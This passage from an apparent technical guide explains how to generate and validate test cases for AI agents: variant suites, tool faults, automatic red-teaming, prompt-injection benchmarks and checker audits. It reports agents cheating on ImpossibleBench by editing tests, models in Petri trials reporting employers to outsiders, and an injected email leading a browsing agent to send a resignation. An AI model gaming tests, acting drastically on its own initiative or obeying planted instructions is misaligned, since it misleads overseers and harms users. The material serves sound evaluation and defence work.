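A model that failed one question in a family usually got the rest right. Each of the 12 best models failed only one question in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed any. A model that lacked the underlying skill would tend to fail the variants together. But different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they had little difficulty with the other three questions.

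These scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had got it wrong. That rule also tends to select faulty questions, since a wrong answer key marks correct answers as failures. A later audit removed 115 of 251 families for problems such as ambiguity, incorrect answers and variants that had drifted from the original task. Anyone who generates many variants and keeps the ones that agents fail will probably need a similar clean-up. The comparison with people is also limited, because four people answered each original question once, with 90.8% accuracy, and nobody measured how consistently they would answer the variants.

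### Making the tools fail

Adding a tool fault to a case doesn't always change the right outcome. If the refund tool times out once and then works, the agent should still make one refund of 40 dollars. The test is harder if the tool pays the customer before it times out, because an agent that retries without checking will pay twice. If the tool never recovers, the agent should tell the customer honestly that the refund wasn't made.

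*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) sets the answer key according to the type of alteration. Cases with altered tool names or indirect requests keep the original expected call and result. When the fault occurs during execution, the key may also specify a new status, a new final result, and whether the agent should retry. In tests of seven models across 15,456 instances, the models had the most difficulty with altered tool output, such as missing evidence or misleading candidates.

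Tool faults also did more damage than difficult users in *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tuned a noise generator to make one strong agent fail while keeping each task solvable, then used it on 24 models. On τ²-bench, the average success rate across all models and settings was 64% without noise, 56% with noise in the user's messages and 42% with noise in the tools. Outright tool failures were the most harmful type.

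Both results depend on the tasks staying solvable. If a tool reports a false price and no other source gives the true one, the agent cannot succeed. On the user's side, contradictory instructions did the most harm, but a customer who contradicts herself may have changed what she wants.

The timing of a fault also matters. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) injects each tool fault at the first call, so that models can be compared fairly at the same step. But Wang and colleagues found that noise in the middle of a run hurt most models' performance more. A suite that breaks only the first call may therefore make agents look more robust than they are.

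A particularly deceptive fault is a tool that reports success but does nothing. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with airline reservations, using only tasks that the agent had already solved with working tools. The tool confirmed a flight change but left the reservation as it was. An agent could discover this by looking up the reservation again before replying to the customer.

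In 101 of 141 runs, the agent treated the false confirmation as true. It had seen the unchanged reservation first in only 17 of those runs; it looked too late in 27 and never looked in 57. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false confirmation once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread it in 30 runs and accepted the confirmation every time.

The same failure can mean that an agent ignored the evidence or that it never looked for any, and He and colleagues argue that a test should show which one happened. The two need different repairs. It's also debatable whether believing a tool's confirmation is a mistake. If the shop wants its agent to confirm each refund in the payment record, the policy should require it. Otherwise, the case can't fairly count as gold data.

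### Missing information and impossible tasks

When a customer with two lamp orders writes "My lamp arrived broken and I'd like my money back", the agent should ask which order she means. Testing this requires a simulated customer who knows the answer and a checker that doesn't fail the agent for asking.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) altered the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-4o shorten each one and leave out details. Agents then worked from the full issue, the short version alone, or the short version with a simulated user who had the full text. Being able to ask the user questions raised success rates by up to 74% compared with the short version alone. With this help, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. But the prompt in this experiment required agents to ask questions, and without that instruction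 they mostly guessed.

The short issues are probably a harder test than real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that vague issues written by people contained more code snippets, error messages and other technical details.

A developer can also make a task impossible on purpose. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification, and told agents to follow the specification and to stop and report any faulty tests. An agent can pass only by breaking these instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them, so the ideal score is zero.

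Claude Sonnet 4 made two versions of each task. For the one-off version, it changed the expected result of a single test. For the conflicting version, it added a second test with a different expected result for the same input. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones.

The lower figure is the safer measure of cheating because no honest program can pass two contradictory tests. A changed expectation might fit a vague specification as well as the old one did, so an honest program could pass it. Zhong and colleagues removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because the original fix or an empty change could pass them. This catches tests that the model failed to alter properly, but the specification may still allow the new result in those that remain.

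When the researchers also let agents end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting versions fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. These are 2025 models, so the rates are out of date, but the method works with any agent. It also avoids the usual difficulty with generated cases, because the developer doesn't need a correct solution to know that a pass is wrong.

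### Why 50 variants are worth fewer than 50 cases

An agent that misreads the refund policy will probably fail every variant of the refund case, so failures after the first add little information.

Suppose a suite has n cases in groups of m, with each group made from one original. Let σ² be the variance of a single result and r the correlation between two results in the same group. The number of passes in a group then has variance

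mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r].

If the cases were independent, the variance would be mσ². The pass rate over the whole suite is therefore only as precise as one from

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent cases. Fifty cases made from 10 originals, with r = 0.6, are worth 50/3.4, or about 15. (Bloom's diversity setting produces a suite of this shape at 0.2.) If the agent passes 60% of them, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, not the 7 that a developer would calculate from 50 independent cases.

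Adding more variants soon stops helping. However many the developer makes, the suite can't provide more information than about 17 unrelated cases, which is the number of originals divided by r. Three new, unrelated cases would add more information than a thousand more variants.

The correlation differs between suites. In Humanity's First Exam it was only 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models, which makes the 544 questions equivalent to roughly 340 to 430 independent ones. Light rewordings of a long agent task probably have a much higher correlation, since the agent has to do the same work each time. Kelly and colleagues account for the correlation by resampling whole families when they calculate margins of error, and a developer can do the same without estimating the correlation itself.

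The same correlation makes the effect of a change easier to measure. When an agent runs both an original and its variant, the difference between its results has variance 2σ²(1 − r). With r = 0.6, that is 40% of the variance for two unrelated cases. Ten originals and their variants can give a fairly precise estimate of how much a broken tool lowers the agent's success rate in those ten situations, even though they give a poor estimate of how often the agent succeeds overall.

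### What a drop in the pass rate can mean

An agent that does worse on variants than on originals may be fragile, but the gap can also come from ordinary variation between runs, a broken variant or memorisation of the originals.

A developer who alters only the cases an agent has just passed can easily mistake run-to-run variation for fragility. If the agent passes each case 80% of the time, its pass rate on those cases will fall from 100% to about 80% on the next run even if the cases are unchanged. The developer can avoid this mistake by also rerunning the original cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) runs each task five times and also tests five paraphrases of it, so the effect of rewording can be compared with the variation between repeated runs.

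Every agent is likely to fail a variant that is broken or hard. In Humanity's First Exam, 15 of 18 models failed a spatial question that reviewers had judged clear and correctly scored. When every agent fails a variant, the developer should therefore read it before deciding whether to delete it. ProbeAgent also generates related tasks around a failure to help find its cause.

Memorisation is a plausible explanation for a drop in scores when the originals are public, the variants are new and the two are equally hard. Kelly and colleagues wrote new originals, and each of the 12 best models had pass^4 scores on the originals and variants that differed by at most 4.5 points, as one would expect if it had memorised neither. Memorisation can also hide a drop, because an agent that remembers the original fix doesn't need the details that the developer removed. In the Ambig-SWE experiment, Qwen 3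 Coder sometimes filled in missing details from its own knowledge, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest leaked data as one possible reason why some models did well on the shortened issues.

Fragility is the best explanation once these others look unlikely. Suppose the refund agent passes the private lamp case in 19 of 20 runs, but in only 11 of 20 when the customer writes in capitals. If the two versions were equally hard, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Once someone has confirmed that the customer still asks for the same 40 dollars in the second version, the developer can reasonably attribute the gap to the agent's fragility.

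## How does automatic red-teaming produce cases, and what do they measure?

Automatic red-teaming searches for inputs that make an agent fail in ways its developers haven't seen. It searches more widely than altering a trusted case, which tests the agent in situations close to one that somebody already thought of. The name comes from security work, where a red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses before a real attacker does.

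The search runs in a loop. A generator, usually a language model, proposes an input. The target agent runs on it, a judge scores how badly the run went, and the score guides the next proposal. At the lamp shop, the generator would write customer messages, and a program would check whether the agent broke the standing rule that no refund may exceed what the customer paid. If messages about two orders at once lead the agent to give larger refunds, the generator writes more of them.

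The aim is to maximise expected failure subject to novelty and validity. Suppose the generator draws each input x from a distribution q, the resulting run leaves a trace z, and the judge gives it a score h(x, z). The search looks for a q that makes

E[h(x, z)]

large, while each new x differs enough from the earlier ones and is a fair test. Without the novelty condition, the generator can repeat one successful message for ever. Without the validity condition, it may produce gibberish that no customer would type, or a situation in which the policy allows the large refund.

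### From sampling to trained attackers

The simplest method is to sample many inputs and keep the ones that cause failures. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot, and a classifier judged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) offensive. The classifier's scores were not used to guide the generation of these questions. The researchers then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies, and the share that did so rose above 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the same word. Training had narrowed the generator's output to one successful pattern, despite a penalty for moving too far from the original model's output.

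*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) forces more variety by storing prompts in an archive of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. At each step, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell, preferring cells where the search has had little success. A model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and the target model answers it. A judge model compares this answer with the one from the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful answer. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against each of two small Llama models.

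Labels alone don't guarantee variety, so Samvelyan and colleagues also reject rewrites that are too similar to the prompt they came from. Without this filter, 99% of the prompts worked, but their measured similarity to one another rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

A generator can also learn to vary its attacks. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, start with a model that writes or extracts a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question that decides whether an attack achieved it. The generator then makes several attempts at each goal. Its reward multiplies a score for success by scores for brevity and, after the first attempt, for difference from what it has already tried. Because the scores are multiplied, the generator can't make up for repetition with success alone. These are the results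 against GPT-4 Turbo, where higher numbers mean more variety:

| Method | Success rate | Variety overall | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| With an older "curiosity" reward for novelty | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| With separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| With goals and several varied attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
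| The same, rewarding variety of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Success in this table means that a general moderation filter flagged the reply. The generators that made several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time when judged by the question written for each goal. They had mostly learned to get something flagged and ignore the goal, so a developer who labeled each case with its intended goal would mislabel nearly all of them. Beutel and colleagues also warn that a generator may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of the target's. Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity test provides some evidence of inflated scores. Its automatic judge counted every prompt as a success against four models, while human experts confirmed between 80% and 94%.

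### Petri: an auditor that holds a conversation

Some failures develop only over many turns. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for them with an auditor, a model that plays everyone the target meets. An audit has four steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes in plain language a situation and a behaviour to investigate.
2. The auditor makes a plan, writes the target's system prompt and invents its tools.
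3. The auditor sends messages as the user and makes up a result whenever the target calls a tool. It can roll the conversation back and try another branch.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, and researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

The auditor adapts to the target's replies during the conversation, but the judge gives a score only at the end. The researcher uses that score to revise the seeds.

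In a first trial with 14 models and 111 seeds, some models with broad powers reported apparent wrongdoing by their fictional employers to outsiders. Anthropic then removed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that this behaviour depended heavily on how much freedom the system prompt gave the model and on whether the company's leaders were involved in the wrongdoing. The models sometimes tried to report harmless acts too, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A high whistleblowing score would not have shown that some of the acts were harmless, which is a good reason to read the transcripts.

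Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) tries to make the scenarios harder to recognise as tests. A classifier checks each of the auditor's turns before it reaches the target and requests a rewrite if something looks implausible. The team also revised the old seeds, mostly by adding concrete background, so that the auditor had less to invent, and by making opportunities for misbehaviour subtler and placing them later. Among Claude models, the measured rate of test awareness fell by a median of 47.3% with both changes, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 21.7% with the revised seeds alone.

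A drawback of greater realism was that some targets overlooked the subtler opportunities, and several models' scores for taking drastic action on their own initiative fell. A lower score could mean either that a model behaved better or that it missed the opportunity. A developer should check that the target read the relevant document before counting a low-scoring run as a pass.

Version 2.0 also added 70 seeds on subjects such as collusion between agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics, bringing the total to 181. Two auditors each ran every seed on each target, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. If a developer added 50 seeds that invite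 flattery, the average flattery score would probably rise even if the model stayed the same.

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, in May 2026 and released version 3.0. Researchers can now change the auditor and the target separately and use Bloom alongside Petri. The largest addition is Dish, which Meridian Labs built with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute. Dish runs the target inside real coding-agent software, such as Claude Code, using that software's own system prompt and tool definitions.

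In Dish, the auditor still invents the results of most tool calls, according to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*. It also rewrites details the software adds about the actual machine, such as the working directory, when they would contradict the scenario. Dish can show what a deployed agent would try to do, but a checker can't inspect a file or database that exists only in the auditor's replies.

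Refusals can also distort the scores. According to Meridian Labs' release notes (through version 3.0.9), a turn goes ahead unchecked if the realism model refuses to assess it, and a transcript's score stays blank if the judge refuses to score it. The most extreme conversations seem the most likely to trigger refusals, so a developer should count the blank scores before trusting an average.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

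Agents also read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in such a text in the hope that the agent will follow them instead of the user's request. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, generate test cases for this by pairing. A user task might be to pay a bill, and an injection task might be to send money to the attacker. Each of the four environments pairs all its user tasks with all its injection tasks, which gives

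40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

cases from only 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Since the cases share so many parts, they provide less information than 629 unrelated ones would.

One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Both can inspect the state of the environment. Debenedetti and colleagues avoid judge models here because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three rates:

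- how often the agent completes user tasks without an attack,
- how often it completes them under attack without doing anything harmful,
- how often the attacker's goal is met.

The attacker's success rate can be misleading on its own, because attacks never succeed against an agent that does nothing. In the 2024 experiments, attacks tended to succeed more often against more capable models, probably because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried.

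The lamp case is easy to convert into a red-teaming case. The attacker could take a document that the customer attaches and hide in it an instruction to refund another order. The right outcome is still one refund of 40 dollars, and the original checker already fails any run that changes another order.

AgentDojo's first attacks were fixed texts. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, added automatic search on 80 pairs of tasks. In their more successful method, a judge model rates from 1 to 10 how far the agent's first response moves towards the attacker's goal, and this rating guides the next attempt. AgentDojo's programs then decide whether the attack succeeded. Separating the two steps is sensible because the generator can use the graded score to detect progress, and a lenient judge can't inflate the final result.

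Against GPT-5, the search succeeded about 5% of the time, and at least one of four independent attempts succeeded for 30% of the pairs. (Each attempt presumably covered several runs, since four single runs at 5% could give at most 20%.) Injections that Hofer and colleagues had tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so a developer who tested GPT-5 only with those would have badly underestimated the risk.

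OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections that work against the company's own browsing agent. The attacker proposes an injection, sees in a simulator how the agent would respond, and revises the injection several times before committing to it. The attacker also sees the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one example, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

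OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks it had found and released the new version to users. The company gives no success rates before and after the training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Rerunning the old attacks would not be enough to measure it, because a new search may still find attacks that work. When Samvelyan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on prompts from their archives, the success rate of similar prompts they had held back fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the trained model still reached a success rate of 39%.

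### From a discovery to a fixed case

Some failures that automatic red-teaming finds happen by chance. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmless messages to an agent that fails 1% of the time, whatever the message says. About ten runs will fail, and their messages will seem to have caused the failures, but the agent will fail again on each one only 1% of the time. If the developer reruns all ten once, there is about a 90% chance that none fails.

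Suppose there are also five messages that really do confuse the agent, each in 60% of runs. The first pass will catch about three of them, along with the ten accidents. The developer can rerun all 13 messages five times each and keep those that fail at least twice. A message that really confuses the agent has a 91% chance of being kept, and an accidental discovery has about a 0.1% chance. The original failure should not count towards the two, because every message on the list has one.

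Accidental failures still matter, since a shop can't ignore an agent that mishandles 1% of its refunds. But the messages didn't cause these failures, so turning those messages into regression cases would be pointless. The developer should instead measure the failure rate on ordinary requests. The judge may also misread the same kind of reply every time, and rerunning can't expose that error.

Conversations are harder to rerun because the auditor's later messages respond to what the target said. The developer can keep the conversation unchanged up to the decisive turn and rerun only what follows. This makes the case repeatable, but a new agent has to continue from replies it might never have written. Alternatively, the auditor can start again from the seed, which is more natural but gives a different test each time. Petri can replay recorded steps, and according to Meridian Labs' release notes,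 it raises an error if the replay departs from the recorded sequence.

Once a failure repeats, the developer can simplify it by delta debugging, as with a production session, and then remove duplicates. Finding duplicates requires comparing causes as well as wording. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from a model trained with the curiosity reward scored as fairly varied on their measure but looked much the same to a human reader. At the shop, if one fix stops ten different messages from causing excessive refunds, the ten probably share a cause, and one or two of them are enough for the regression suite.

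Finally, a person has to confirm that the behaviour was wrong and write down what the agent should have done. A rule was enough for the search, but it can be too weak for a finished case. Order 4417 cost 190 dollars in total, so an agent that refunded the bookcase along with the lamp would still obey the rule against refunding more than the customer paid. The finished case should require a refund of exactly 40 dollars.

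### Why the searched model can look worst

A test set built from one agent's failures can make that agent look worse than equally capable agents, even if every failure is real and repeatable. Suppose agents A and B each always fail 200 of the same 1,000 cases, and 40 of those failures are shared. Both score 80% on the full set. If the developer keeps only the 200 cases that A fails, A scores 0% and B still scores 80%. Rerunning the cases won't correct this, because A fails them every time.

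Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models and four tests of language understanding. They used each model in turn to filter out easy questions, then ranked all 18 on the questions that remained. When the filter used the same base model as the model being ranked, that model dropped several places, unless it was among the weakest and had no room to fall, and no model rose. The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter.

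Some of the remaining questions may also have been faulty. On the two tests with individual human labels, annotators disagreed more often on the questions left by stronger filters. With the strongest filter on one test, no model scored above 45%, though most had scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. When scores are that close, a few disputed questions can change the models' ranking.

Rainbow Teaming shows the same problem with searched prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues tested the prompts they had found against each of four models on the other three and on GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced a harmful answer in at least one of four tries:

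| Model searched | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

Llama 2 looks like the least safe of the five on the prompts found against it and the safest on all the others.

The shop can avoid this bias by comparing two agents only on cases that were not found by searching against either of them. It can also search against each agent separately, with the same generator, judge and number of tries. That is fairer, though the result still depends on the generator. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger attacker models wrote more effective injections and that some safety-trained ones refused to write any. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring the difficulty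 of the cases with the model used to select them.

A similar bias affects comparisons between versions of one agent. If every case in the suite was selected because the old version failed it, almost any new version will look like an improvement. The developer also needs cases that the old version passed, or a new search for failures in both versions.

### Why a success rate is not a prevalence

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and what the attacker knows and can do. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the tests measure them accurately. Comparing a rate based on single tries with one based on the best of many is a mistake similar to comparing two-year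 survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. For example, an input that causes failure 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tries.

Prevalence is the agent's average chance of failing, f(x), across types of request x, with each type weighted by its share of real use, p(x). RealClawBench's weighted score is weighted the same way but uses the pass rate instead of the chance of failing.

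A search adjusts q to make Σ q(x) · f(x) large, then reports that sum. Suppose one request in 100,000 to a shop's agent mentions two orders in a way that makes the agent fail half the time. A search that finds this wording may report a 50% attack success rate, although the failure will occur in only about one in 200,000 real requests. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, the same chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of the questions from one generator and over 40% of those from another. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot would offend real users, because a model wrote all the questions.

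When an agent faces real attackers, the prevalence of failures in ordinary use can understate the risk. An attacker who knows which wording causes a failure will use it on purpose, so the input distribution p(x) can change suddenly. The success rate under search is then more relevant, but it measures only what one generator achieved in a limited number of tries, and a better generator might succeed more often.

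A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret than a random sample that contains none. If 1,000 independently sampled messages all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on messages from that source is below about 0.3%. An unsuccessful search doesn't provide a similar limit on what a different search would find.

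## When an agent fails a generated case, can automatic checks tell which is at fault?

Automatic checks can find many broken cases, especially those with faults that appear as soon as the case runs. They are much less reliable when a case runs smoothly but its expected outcome is wrong.

The better the agent, the more often the case is to blame. Suppose a share b of the cases reject every correct run, and the agent fails a share f of the sound cases. The share of its failures that come from faulty cases is then

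b / (b + (1 − b)f).

If 5% of the cases are faulty and an agent fails all of them, they account for about 10% of its failures when it also fails half of the sound cases, and 51% when it fails only 5% of the sound cases.

Established benchmarks also record failures that are not the agent's fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits failures on five benchmarks and finds that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. The checker rejected acceptable work in 10.7% of the failures, and the task was broken in 4.7%. The errors were concentrated in benchmarks that match the text of an answer or send agents onto the open web. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures from WorkArena, whose programs inspect the final state.

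### Seven faults

| Fault | In the refund case | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expected outcome | The checker expects 36 dollars, because the generator invented a 10% handling fee | Both errors: the checker fails the right refund and passes the wrong one |
| Unstated requirement | The refund must carry the code DMG-01, which appears nowhere the agent can look | False rejection |
| Missing information | The order holds two lamps at different prices, and the simulated customer can't say which one broke | False rejection of an agent that sensibly stops, though a lucky guess passes |
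| Impossible task | Order 4417 isn't in the test database | False rejection in effect, since even a perfect agent fails |
| Rewarded shortcut | The checker looks for the words "refund issued" in the last message | False acceptance |
| Exposed solution | A file in the agent's folder gives the expected refund | False acceptance, since the agent passes without working anything out |
| Unstable environment | The test uses today's date, so the 30-day refund period runs out next month | Usually false rejection |

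Agents can pass by taking a shortcut that the grader rewards or by finding an exposed solution, so a developer who investigates only failures will never notice these faults. The environment can also give the checker false information. In a clinical benchmark examined in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), a tool reports that it has written a record when it hasn't, and the grader accepts the report as evidence.

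Small faults in a scorer can have large effects on results. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test whether systems apply written rules correctly. One tax scorer deleted the decimal point before reading an answer, which turned $259,487.13 into $25,948,713. Correcting the scorer raised the acceptance rate by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. In another benchmark, an agent had to report the cost of some equipment and say whether the budget covered it. The checker gave full marks to replies that had the right totals but the wrong conclusion about the budget.

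### Checks that run the case

The simplest useful check runs the case twice, once with the reference solution, which must pass, and once with an agent that does nothing, which must fail. This catches most impossible tasks and any checker that passes everything. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) applied it to 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. In 24 of them the reference solution changes nothing in the database, and for 23 of those an agent that did nothing earned full marks. The lamp shop would have the same problem with a lamp delivered 40 days ago, because the right refund is zero. An agent that never answers the customer would leave the database correct, so the checker has to test the reply as well.

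These two runs can't show that the expected outcome is right. In RuleArena Tax, the program that calculates the reference answers leaves out an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. When Xiao and Cai restored it, 27 of 300 answers changed. Rerunning the old program would have reproduced the mistake.

Repeating a check can show whether its verdict is stable. Zhang and colleagues ran the solutions to 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times, and the verdict changed for only two tasks. Judge models can be much less stable. The tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas uses one judge model for all 500 of its tasks. When that judge scored identical answers twice at temperature zero, its verdict changed on 72 tasks.

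Three runs on one afternoon won't reveal slower changes, such as the search engine shutdowns that broke some of the open-web tasks. A case can also break on a new machine. The reference solutions for 22 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 failed their own tests on the system that Zhang and colleagues used. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes the maintenance of an earlier version, requires a known correct solution to run reliably within the benchmark's time and resource limits. A developer can rerun the reference solution on a schedule and before blaming an agent for any new failure.

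Mutants, which are altered versions of a correct solution, test the checker more strictly than a run that does nothing. *Screen2Bench* (2026), which builds computer-use tasks from screen recordings, alters the reference solution by leaving out an action, typing different text or choosing the next option in a list. The checker must reject every altered version, as well as the final state of every other task's solution. When Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote tasks without the Screen2Bench system, 17 of the 24 failed the full set of tests. *AGIBenchmark* goes further by requiring each of its 147 deliberately wrong runs to fail on exactly the point it gets wrong, which rules out a checker that rejects a bad run for an irrelevant reason.

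On 33 of the τ²-bench tasks, the checker rejected a run that did nothing but accepted at least one near miss. On average, these checkers caught only 53% of the near misses. A refund checker with this weakness might reject a missing refund but accept one for the wrong amount, such as $41.

Someone still has to review the mutants that pass, because changing a solution doesn't always make it wrong. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 altered results. Zhang and colleagues found that 34 of these still met every requirement, while the other 10 exposed gaps in the tests. It's also worth testing whether a checker accepts a correct run that differs from the reference solution, such as one that looks up the order twice. None of the τ²-bench checkers failed this test.

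Independent solvers take more compute, since each attempt is a full rollout, but they find interpretations that nobody thought of. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), four combinations of model and harness attempted all 731 tasks in a coding benchmark, and a judge model attributed each failure to the agent or the task. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which had been missed by an earlier audit that only read the files. In one task, two agents followed the instruction and reported an application's name as "Sample.app". The test checked for "Sample", because the reference solution removed the ending, which the instruction didn't mention. The maintainers eventually repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

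A language model can also compare the requirements in the instruction with what the checker tests. The reviewer in *Anchor* traces each requirement through the solver, the instruction, the data and the checker, and reports any mismatch, such as a limit in the instruction that the checker never tests.

### ProbeAgent: running the case, then reading it

ProbeAgent (Huang et al., November 2026) offers the best evidence of how these checks work together on generated cases. The system starts from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks, in areas such as data analysis, customer service and law. A task qualifies only if its checker can be inspected, its reference solution passes, an agent that does nothing fails, and the agent under study fails it once.

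A builder model then writes a new case, which can change the setting or the working conditions but has to keep the original question and required outcome. Huang and colleagues check this separately, because a case can lose the original question or outcome and still work. In one example, a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines became an unrelated coding task. If the new checker and the new reference solution agree, running them won't reveal the change.

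The new case then has to pass three admission checks:

1. Execution. The reference solution must pass, and doing nothing must fail.
2. Reading. An inspection of the checker's source looks for tests that are hidden or that depend on something outside the case.
3. Review. A model in a separate session compares the instruction with the implementation and looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and exposed solutions. It has to give reasons based on the instruction and the checker, and it can't change anything.

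A rejected case goes back to the builder, which has at most five rounds or 30 minutes to get it right. Over 1,451 rounds, the execution check rejected 349 candidates. The reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed it, or about 58% of those that got that far. The reading check rejected none. These are the reviewer's findings, and a round can have more than one:

| Finding | Rounds |
|---|---|
| A shortcut earns the reward without the intended work | 565 |
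| The checker doesn't test the requested outcome | 323 |
| The checker imposes an unstated requirement | 255 |
| The instruction leaves out a rule that the task needs | 220 |
| Nobody could follow the instruction as written | 92 |
| Nothing in the case implements something the task claims | 81 |
| The reviewer can't see some of the checker's tests | 59 |
| The environment exposes the solution | 51 |

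Shortcuts are at the top of the list because the execution check almost never detects them. The check uses a reference solution that does the work properly and an empty run that does nothing, and neither takes a shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite problem in checkers that a model wrote without seeing any solution. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, these checkers rejected an empty run 97% of the time but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The two results are compatible because ProbeAgent's execution check removes any checker that rejects the reference solution, so the cases that reach its reviewer are more likely to be too lenient. A developer who has no reference solution should suspect the checker first when an agent fails.

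The reviewer's counts can't be used as a defect rate for generated cases, because one bad case can go through five rounds and be counted five times, and Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the 638 rejections were justified. Their manual audit of 20 randomly chosen admitted environments found faults that the checks had missed. One environment had a wrong expected value, and six, including that one, had either this fault or an ambiguous output format. Some checkers, for example, required a particular spacing or field order that the instruction never specified. With a sample this small, the true share of environments with either fault could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, and even 15% is too high for gold data.

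Two other checks are more encouraging. In an automatic comparison, only 2.2% of 222 eligible cases had changed the original task's expected answer. The reference solution passed in all nine audited environments that every agent had failed. These passes show that a solution exists, but not that an agent could work out the required format from the instruction.

### Does one failure reveal a general weakness?

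Failure on a sound case can still be misleading, because the cause may be peculiar to that task. ProbeAgent therefore tests each explanation of a failure on sibling tasks. A model reads the failed run and names the mistake and the condition that seems to trigger it. The builder then writes new cases that keep the condition but change details such as the subject, the data, the tools or the output format. If an agent analysed a CSV file and stopped without saving its report, a sibling might ask for a database query whose result also has to be saved.

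For the refund of 4,417 dollars, the suspected trigger is an identifying number that appears near an amount of money. In one sibling case, a gym member with a numeric membership number could ask for a partial refund. In another, a hotel guest could dispute a minibar charge on a numbered booking. The agent would show the same weakness if it refunded the membership number or booking number as a dollar amount.

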